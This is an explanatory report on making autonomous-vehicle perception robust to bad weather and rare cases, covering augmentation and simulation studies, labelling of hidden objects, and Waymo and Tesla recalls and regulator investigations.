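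Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, tested transfer on K-Radar, a driving dataset of lidar and radar recordings in seven kinds of weather. They simulated fog, snow and wet ground at three strengths on its clear scenes. They trained one set of detectors on clear scenes and light fog, and another on those plus light snow and light wet ground. The table gives the bird's-eye-view average precision (AP) for cars of L4DR, an existing detector that combines lidar and radar.

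| Simulated test weather | Trained on light fog: light / medium / heavy | Trained on all three light effects: light / medium / heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 64.4% / 41.0% / 31.5% | 65.6% / 44.4% / 35.1% |
| Snow | 21.4% / 21.9% / 22.4% | 34.2% / 36.0% / 34.2% |
| Wet ground | 72.2% / 64.6% / 69.1% | 73.5% / 67.2% / 67.1% |

Adding the other two effects raised the AP in snow by 12 to 14 points, so light fog had been a poor substitute for snow. The gain was about as large in heavy snow as in light snow, so the training carried over to a severity that was not in the training data. The detector needed hardly any preparation for wet ground.

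Real snow was harder. L4DR reached 30.6% in real heavy snow after training on real light snow, and 31.7% after training on real rain and sleet. Training on light snow was therefore no better than training on rain and sleet. Heavy snow may differ from light snow in more than the number of flakes, for example by settling on the sensor.

Transfer between different kinds of weather can also work well. Khatounabadi and colleagues trained lidar detectors on simulated and real snow and tested them in real rain. Mean AP rose by 6.0 points for one detector and 4.9 for the other, slightly more than the 5.0 and 4.2 points gained by training on rain. This fits the finding that similarity matters, because snowflakes and raindrops both remove some lidar points and weaken others. "Rain" and "snow" may be the wrong categories for judging similarity.

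One reply is to stop preparing for particular kinds of weather. Li and colleagues' method, DCDA, tries to turn the lidar features of any damaged scene back into features typical of clear weather. It adds noise to the features and removes it in three steps, using the radar data as a guide because weather affects radar less. During training, the method minimises

L = L_diff + 0.5 · L_det + 0.05 · L_adv.

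L_diff penalises changes to the original features, and its weight shrinks as training goes on. L_det is the error of a fixed detector trained only on clear weather, so the repaired features have to work with that detector. L_adv is high when a second fixed network identifies the features as coming from bad weather.

After training on real clear weather, rain and sleet, DCDA raised AP on four unseen kinds of real weather from 66.0% to 72.7%, but processing time rose from 30 to 71 milliseconds per frame. The advantage disappeared in the worst conditions, with DCDA scoring below L4DR in simulated heavy snow in both training set-ups.

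*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also includes tests with faults stronger than those in training, but for each fault it reports only the network's uncertainty. In the most severe third of tests, which included such faults, 12 of 13 fault types raised the uncertainty to at least 3.2 times its normal level. The exception was a colour shift, at 1.1 times. The uncertainty is therefore usually a useful sign of a severe fault, but these figures don't show that the network could still drive with one.

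### Simulated and recorded weather

*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated sensor problems with recorded ones. The team drove about 700 km in and around Beijing in winter with a camera, a lidar and two radars. They recorded snow, fog, glare, tunnels and misted lenses, and applied published simulators to some of their clear recordings. The table gives a camera-based detector's average precision (AP) for cars. The simulated column omits one simulator that apparently didn't change the images.

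| Condition | Real, trained on clear data | Simulated, trained on clear data | Real, trained on real problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2% | 21.8% to 31.4% | 23.3% |
| Moderate snow | 9.1% | 15.4% to 22.4% | 22.0% |
| Fog | 7.9% | 22.7% to 30.6% | 21.5% |
| Strong light | 22.4% | 15.5% to 31.5% | 17.7% |
| Blurred image | 15.0% | 23.3% to 29.6% | 14.4% |

The simulated light snow was about as difficult as real light snow, but the simulated fog was far too easy. A developer who relied on the fog simulations would have expected about three times the real AP. Training on real problems helped a lot in fog and moderate snow, but not in the other conditions.

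The comparison has a serious weakness because the simulated and real images show different streets. A lidar detector trained on clear data scored 54.1% in real light snow but only 33.2% in several simulated conditions. Because that last figure recurs exactly, it is probably the score on unaltered clear scenes. If so, the clear scenes were harder than the snowy ones, and the difference is little evidence of how good the simulators are. Wang and colleagues also count a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the real one, but two different kinds of damage can lower a score equally.

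A more useful test is whether training on simulated weather improves detection in real weather. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*. They trained a camera-based detector on daytime or dry recordings from nuScenes, with and without simulated corruptions, and tested it on recordings of real night or rain. The main score in their benchmark, RoboBEV, is the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines AP with errors in position, size, direction and speed.

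Khatounabadi and colleagues added real recordings without human labels to their simulated weather. A detector trained on summer data labels the rainy or snowy frames, including many false objects. Where a labelled box contains few lidar points (fewer than 50 for a car), the method moves the points onto the surface of a well-scanned object of that class from the summer data. A bush wrongly labelled as a car then at least has the shape of a car, so a detector trained on these frames doesn't learn that cars look like bushes.

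The table shows how much of the difference in score between good and bad conditions each approach removed. Scores are NDS in the first two rows and mean AP in the others.

| Real test, and what was added to training | Good conditions | Bad, before | Bad, after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, simulated corruptions | 38.7% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Rain, simulated corruptions | 38.5% | 32.0% | 33.0% | 15% |
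| Snow, simulated snow | 57.2% | 24.3% | 32.0% | 23% |
| Snow, real frames | 57.2% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 18% |
| Snow, both | 57.2% | 24.3% | 31.3% | 21% |
| Rain, simulated rain | 55.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% | −4% |
| Rain, real frames | 55.9% | 21.4% | 25.4% | 12% |
| Rain, both | 55.9% | 21.4% | 25.6% | 12% |

None of these methods closed even a quarter of the gap. No method could close all of it, because part of the loss comes from objects that the weather hides. Real frames were the safer choice because they helped in both rain and snow, while simulated rain made performance worse. In snow, simulation alone did slightly better than the combination. Doubling the simulated snowfall rate raised the mean AP from 32.0% to 32.5%, but doubling the rate again lowered the mean AP to 30.6%.

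Li and colleagues also tested their simulation-trained detectors in six kinds of real bad weather. L4DR averaged 50.6% after training with simulated light fog, 56.1% when simulated snow and wet ground were added, and 65.4% after training on real rain and sleet. This comparison favours real data because the real training data covered two of the six test conditions and may also have added new roads. DCDA scored higher than L4DR after both kinds of simulated training, at 54.2% and 58.8%. But when the score also required the correct height, DCDA scored 27.3% after the broader simulated training, compared with 30.0% for L4DR.

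### When the signal is gone

Blur and snow leave traces of an object in the image that a network can learn to use, but a dead camera leaves none. Xie and colleagues trained five camera-based detectors with and without their eight simulated corruptions. The table gives the change in NDS, in points.

| Detector | Undamaged images | Motion blur | Snow | Missing cameras | Lost frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
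| BEVFormer | −0.1 | +13.3 | +19.5 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| DETR3D | +0.3 | +11.9 | +19.1 | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| PETR | −2.9 | +15.1 | +12.1 | −1.2 | −2.3 |
| PETRv2 | +0.6 | +6.0 | +6.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| BEVDet | −1.7 | +9.7 | +16.9 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In the missing-camera test, two, four or five of the six cameras went dark. If only one camera covers the area to the left of the car and that camera is dark, the network receives the same input whether or not a cyclist is there, so it has to give the same answer in both cases. More training can only teach it how often cyclists are there on average.

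Information can still come from other sources, such as a neighbouring camera with an overlapping view or an earlier frame. Augmentation alone evidently didn't teach these detectors to use such sources well. A method called M-BEV trains for this directly by hiding parts of the input and making the network reconstruct them. In Xie and colleagues' test, it raised PETR's score from 23.5% to 27.6% with missing cameras and from 23.4% to 27.2% with lost frames. When cameras failed, a detector that combined short and long histories of frames kept 71% of its accuracy, compared with 65% for versions that used only one.

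Adding a different type of sensor can offer more than augmentation, but a network can come to depend too heavily on one sensor. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, scored 71.4% with both and 68.0% without its cameras. When Xie and colleagues removed all lidar points outside a 90-degree sector in front of the car, BEVFusion scored 33.4%, well below the 41.2% of a version trained on cameras alone. With no lidar points at all, the fusion models they tested failed completely. A fusion model can also do worse with poor camera images than a model that uses no cameras. On darkened images, BEVFusion scored 67.9%, while its lidar-only version scored 69.3%.

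Tao and colleagues' method estimates how reliable each part of the camera image and the lidar scan is, and gives the unreliable parts less weight before combining the two. They tested it in the CARLA simulator, using a driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. With both sensors damaged, their system scored 38.2 out of 100, compared with 24.5 for TransFuser, a standard fusion network trained on the same data. The test used new routes, but its faults came from the same catalogue as those in training.

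### Labels for objects nobody can see

A car in artificial fog can keep its label after its contrast has almost gone, as in the earlier example of a dark car 80 grey levels darker than the road behind it. In fog with 50 m visibility, that difference at distance d is

80 · exp(−0.06d).

At 85 m, the brightness of the car and the road differs by about half a grey level. A camera stores brightness in whole numbers, so beyond that distance the two usually get the same value.

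Suppose that a tenth of such blank patches have a car in the labels. If the network gives a probability q for a car, its average loss is

−0.1 · ln q − 0.9 · ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.1. An answer of 10% would be an honest statement of ignorance. But the network also sees the nearest few metres of the street, which the fog barely changes, and the training set contains the same street in clear weather. It can lower its loss further by recognising the street and reporting the car it has memorised there. In a new street, this habit can produce confident guesses in blank fog.

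The same problem arises with lidar. Khatounabadi and colleagues used a simulator called LISA, which keeps every labelled box, even when it has deleted almost all the points inside. In their example scenes, the retrained detectors found more of the real objects but also raised more false alarms. The researchers didn't trace the cause, and errors in the automatic labels could explain the false alarms just as well as the nearly empty boxes could.

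Instead of deleting the labels of hidden objects, developers can make them count for less, as Tao and colleagues do. Their augmentation program records the damage M to each part of the input, from 0 for none to 1 for total destruction. The training loss is

loss = loss on the clean copy + λ · (1 − M) · loss on the damaged copy.

If M is 0.9, the label on the damaged copy has a tenth of its normal weight. The method also trains the network to report its uncertainty V, with the target

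log V = log V_clean + αM.

For most outputs α is 3, so the target uncertainty for a fully destroyed area is e³ (about 20) times the normal uncertainty. This works because the program has an exact record of what it damaged. Real fog data has no such record, although a developer could estimate one from the visibility and each object's distance.

If no sensor can detect objects far enough ahead, the vehicle has to drive more cautiously. Suppose it brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of one second. Its stopping distance in metres is then v + v²/12, where v is its speed in m/s. With reliable perception up to 50 m, it can drive at about 69 km/h and still stop in time for a stationary object. With 25 m, the limit is about 44 km/h.

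To slow down, the vehicle must notice that it can't see well, an issue that also arises in the investigations of Tesla's low-visibility crashes. In *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) tested a network that estimates a camera's health from its images. Over 610 short clips, its estimates correlated only weakly (0.34) with the true values. The correlation was 0.77 for underexposure, 0.29 for snow, and slightly negative for sensor noise. This was a simple baseline tested on ten scenes, so better monitors are surely possible.

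### Effects nobody thought to simulate

A simulator covers only effects that somebody has thought of. Wang and colleagues recorded cars covered in snow and a lens that misted over because of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. The usual snow simulators produce falling snow but neither of these effects. Unlabelled fleet recordings can contain such effects before anyone has identified them, which is a good reason to use active learning alongside augmentation.

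Generative models can add new objects as well as weather. Strictly speaking, this goes beyond augmentation, because a new object needs a new label. Adding objects could help with semantic corner cases, but generators also learn from recordings, where the same objects are rare. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan trained a driving-video generator that takes a box, a category, a picture and a text description for each object. Many rare objects appeared in fewer than five clips each in their data, and general training didn't make the generator draw these objects reliably.

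They therefore tuned the generator separately for each rare object. Half of the tuning samples showed the object and half showed ordinary driving. To preserve the generator's existing abilities, they tuned it with LoRA, the lighter method described earlier, for a few hundred steps.

Cheng and colleagues tested a truck carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving had yielded fewer than five clips of such trucks. They generated 500 ten-second clips and added them to 50,000 real ones. A detector's recall on these trucks rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, while its mean AP on the regular test set stayed about the same (66.7% before and 66.8% after).

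This is the strongest evidence here that generated data can make up for a lack of real data on a rare case, even with only a handful of real examples. But the test set had only 99 labelled boxes, which probably show very few different trucks. If Cheng and colleagues tuned the generator on the same trucks, the result overstates how well the detector would recognise others. They also didn't train a detector on repeated copies of the few real clips, so the gain from generation over simple oversampling is unknown.

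Generated labels can be wrong too. A vision-language model classified 90.6% of generated objects as belonging to the requested category, compared with 95.4% of objects in real video. Only 62.7% of generated objects matched the reference picture, compared with 87.0% in real video.

The generator can also work without real clips of the rare object. A developer edits one frame, for instance by replacing a bus with a cement mixer, and the generator continues the scene. Cheng and colleagues show examples of this but don't test whether the generated scenes improve a detector. In either case, somebody first has to know that cement mixers or tree-carrying trucks are a problem for the detector.

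### Scores that overstate robustness

The five detectors in Xie and colleagues' experiment gained 6 to 20 points in snow, but the test used the same snow simulation as the training. Another detector trained with simulated corruptions gained 1 point in real rain and 4 points in real night scenes. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the detectors and conditions differ, but the figures from real scenes are a better guide for a developer. Xie and colleagues warn that training on the benchmark's own corruptions defeats its purpose, which is to measure how well models perform on corruptions they weren't trained on.

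Even a sound validation set can be misleading. In *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a UG2+ workshop competition on labelling pixels in images taken in bad conditions. The images came from fixed outdoor cameras, with 513 scenes for training and validation and 38 for the final test.

| Network | Validation mIoU | Test mIoU | Drop |
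|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B5 | 65.7% | 49.9% | 15.8 points |
| Their network, partly adapted | 65.7% | 59.9% | 5.8 points |
| Their network, fully adapted | 66.4% | 59.9% | 6.5 points |

The first two networks performed equally well in validation but differed by 10 points in the test. The last step in adapting their own network raised its validation score by 0.7 points but did not improve its test score.

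Xu and colleagues credit the smaller drop to their training recipe, which included artificial blur, darkness, snow, haze and glare. Altering half of the clean training images raised the validation score from 65.7% to 66.4%, but altering all of them lowered it to 64.5%. They measured the effect of each part of the recipe only on the validation set, and SegFormer-B5 is a different and much larger network, so the recipe may not be the cause of the smaller drop. They also matched the mix of artificial effects to the known mix in the test set, such as 29% blur, but a carmaker can't know next winter's weather that precisely.

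### The cost in clear weather

Training on damaged images can make a network worse on undamaged ones. Of the five detectors in Xie and colleagues' study, PETR lost 2.9 points on undamaged images and BEVDet lost 1.7. A plausible reason is that the network learns to rely less on fine detail, which helps in clear weather but is removed by blur and fog.

Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how often the vehicle meets the damage. Averaged over all eight corruptions, PETR gained 6.9 points. If f is the share of driving in such conditions, the average score improves when

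6.9 · f > 2.9 · (1 − f),

that is, when f is more than about 30%. For BEVDet, the threshold is about 20%. Both thresholds are probably too low, because the gains come from the same simulated corruptions as the training. On the other hand, a missed pedestrian in snow may matter more than a small loss of accuracy on a clear day, and an average treats them alike.

Accuracy falls most when damaged data replace clear data instead of adding to them. When Wang and colleagues trained their camera detector on recordings with real sensor problems instead of clear recordings, its AP fell from 38.8% to 25.1% on what appear to be unaltered clear images.

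Augmentation can also raise accuracy in clear weather. Three of Xie and colleagues' five detectors stayed within 0.6 points of their original score, and two of those three improved slightly. In the Bosch study described earlier, generated weather raised the mIoU on clear images by about 3 points. Altered copies add variety, which can keep a network from fitting its training images too closely.

Starting from a stronger pretrained network can also offset the drop in performance on undamaged images. Xie and colleagues rebuilt BEVDet on CLIP, a network trained on a huge number of captioned images. They first trained only the detection part and then the whole network. With corruptions in the training data, this version scored 36.7% on undamaged images, compared with 33.3% for the ordinary BEVDet trained on the same corruptions and 35.0% for the ordinary BEVDet trained without them.

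Another option is to leave clear scenes alone. Li and colleagues' system checks each frame and skips the repair step if the weather looks normal. It made this decision correctly 99.8% of the time. Accuracy in normal weather stayed at 68.4%, and average processing time fell from 71 to 60 milliseconds. In unseen weather, AP was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% when the system repaired every frame.

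## What has happened when developers fixed rare failures in vehicles on the road?

The experiments described so far tested models on recordings or in simulators. On public roads, a developer also has to notice the failure, find the part of the software that caused it and get a correction into every car. Public records describe a few attempts by Waymo and Tesla to do this.

### From a recording to an update

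A vehicle records more than it can upload, so its software typically saves short clips when triggered by events such as hard braking or a request for remote help. Developers select and label data, as in NVIDIA's night-driving project, then retrain the model, test it on old and new cases, and release it gradually.

Some fixes need no new labels. Waymo's account of its school-bus recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus on 22 September 2025 and then drove on too early. Staff found the event through field monitoring, and in October engineers traced a rise in such events to a software change. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The account doesn't mention labelling or retraining.

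### Waymo's school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a hinged stop sign). On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency considered that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

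Waymo told NHTSA that its software includes features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to clear the road. The correction gives waiting for the bus priority over clearing the road.

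By this account, the cars had recognised the buses and were already yielding to them. The fault was in prediction and the driving decision, so more labelled images of school buses would probably not have fixed it. An update introduced the fault, so a fleet can start to fail in a situation it used to handle.

The fault may not explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations in a letter of 20 November (Austin ISD (2025)). Blad (2026) reported in January, in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May. Some of those may predate the August release.

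### Violations after the fix

Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so the district could keep count while Waymo installed the correction.

| Date | Event | Violations in Austin since August |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo starts installing the correction | 14 |
| 20 November | Three days after Waymo finished | 19 |
| 1 December | Waymo has received another citation | 20 |
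| 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gives a wrong answer (see below) | 24 |

Some of the cars in the five violations after 5 November may still have been running the old software, but that can't explain the later violations. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported the 20th citation, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dated the next four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

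Waymo filed recall 25E084 on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. The company believed that its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Austin's violation counts are too small to show whether the correction helped. The district put the rate before 20 November at 1.5 violations a week. There were roughly four and a half school weeks from then until 12 January, so the old rate would have produced about seven violations. The district counted five, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This comparison also doesn't adjust for any change in the number of Waymo cars in the city.

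In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* quotes the company describing the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Travis Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the tests seemed intended to improve how the cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals.

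Of these cases, this session comes closest to deliberately collecting rare samples. The public accounts don't mention whether Waymo labelled the recordings or trained on them. The district's head of transport complained that two or three more violations followed, but this is weak evidence about the value of the data. Waymo had needed weeks to correct a fault it had already identified, so a model trained on the new recordings was very unlikely to be in the cars by mid-December. Four hours with seven buses would yield thousands of frames but few independent examples, and a parking lot lacks the traffic of a real bus stop.

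Pickford told the Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning". About 98% of the drivers the district cited in the first semester didn't get a second citation. The comparison is harsh on Waymo, because the same software drives a whole fleet and encounters far more school buses than one person does. But it reflects a real difference, since a flaw in that software can recur in any of the cars until the developer removes it.

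### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The 12 January incident involved a human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On a clear, dry morning in Austin, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

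The perception system had recognised enough for the car to stop and the software to send the right question. Its estimate of whether the signals were active may have been uncertain, in which case more labelled images of flashing lights and stop arms could have helped. But if the software sends this question at every school bus, the estimate may not have been uncertain.

The worker's mistake calls for different remedies, such as better training for workers or a clearer video feed. Waymo could also change the driving rule, for example by having the car wait for a second opinion whenever its cameras show an extended stop arm. A vehicle can therefore be unsafe around school buses even if its model was trained on many of them and handles them well.

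The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. Its investigation also covers an incident two days later, and the agency added one from 25 March, according to Talk1370.

### The recall query of November 2026

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

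Even if most incidents came after the correction, the cars didn't necessarily get worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before 17 November 2025, while the period since then could be almost a year long. If there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the following twelve, the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to 5.

NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Austin's published count has more violations before the correction than after it, so NHTSA is presumably also using incidents that Waymo reported. Whatever the rate, the query concerns a failure that continued after Waymo believed it had fixed it.

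Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the event that Waymo's field monitoring found on 22 September 2025.

The rate of violations per encounter would be stronger evidence. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer said that the company's cars met thousands of school buses a week, according to Blad. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, a developer needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Waymo's fleet would have that many within weeks, but staging as many with borrowed buses before a release would be hard.

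### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either didn't detect conditions such as glare and airborne dust or warned the driver only immediately before the crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA also learned from Tesla's responses of further crashes in similar conditions,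 in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA plans to examine six more incidents that may be related, according to EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* (2026).

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, and began developing an update to the warning system the day after the report. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Those three drivers might only have got an earlier warning, and would still have had to react in time.

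Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. "Labelling" here seems to mean tags on crash records, not boxes drawn on images. Such tags also matter for active learning, because a developer who can't find known failures has few examples to use when searching for similar recordings.

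On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If so, the cameras had been recording useful information that the earlier processing lost. When dust or glare leaves no trace of the vehicle ahead in the camera data, the driver needs a warning or the car needs another type of sensor.

NHTSA's documents don't establish which of these situations applied in each crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), could help settle this. NHTSA asked whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash, and how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for all materials related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". All nine crashes were still under investigation at that time.

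### Keeping cars away from floods

The fix in Waymo's flooded-lane recall changes where the cars drive and leaves the perception system unchanged. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Perception had again worked at least in part. The cameras may not have been able to measure the water's depth, but a cautious driving rule would stop the car without that information.

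The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict its cars at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It filed the recall for 3,791 vehicles on 6 May and was still working on a final remedy.

This interim remedy reduces how often the cars encounter floods, rather than adding flood examples to the training data. It took effect within a day, whereas the school-bus correction reached the last car eight weeks after the first known event. The restriction reduces service, and it works only if Waymo can predict where floods are likely.

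School buses are easier to predict than floods. In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBS News. A pause would have prevented most violations whatever their cause, but it would have suspended service for more than eight hours every school day.

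### Fixes that worked

These cases can't be used to estimate what share of fixes succeed, because regulators and reporters look into fixes that seem to have failed. It is also unclear from the public documents whether Waymo or Tesla used active learning or augmentation on these problems, or whether either method would have been enough.

Waymo's overall safety record suggests that many of its fixes work, though it doesn't show the effect of any one fix. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the same cities, and independent analyses supported its claim to be safer.

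The school-bus correction may have partly succeeded. When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, the last citation it linked to the fault was from 14 November, three days before it finished installing the correction. It didn't link the citation that the district had reported on 1 December. If Waymo classified these incidents correctly, the correction removed the intended fault, and later violations had other causes, as the one on 12 January apparently did. NHTSA's query into the causes of the later incidents should show whether that is true.
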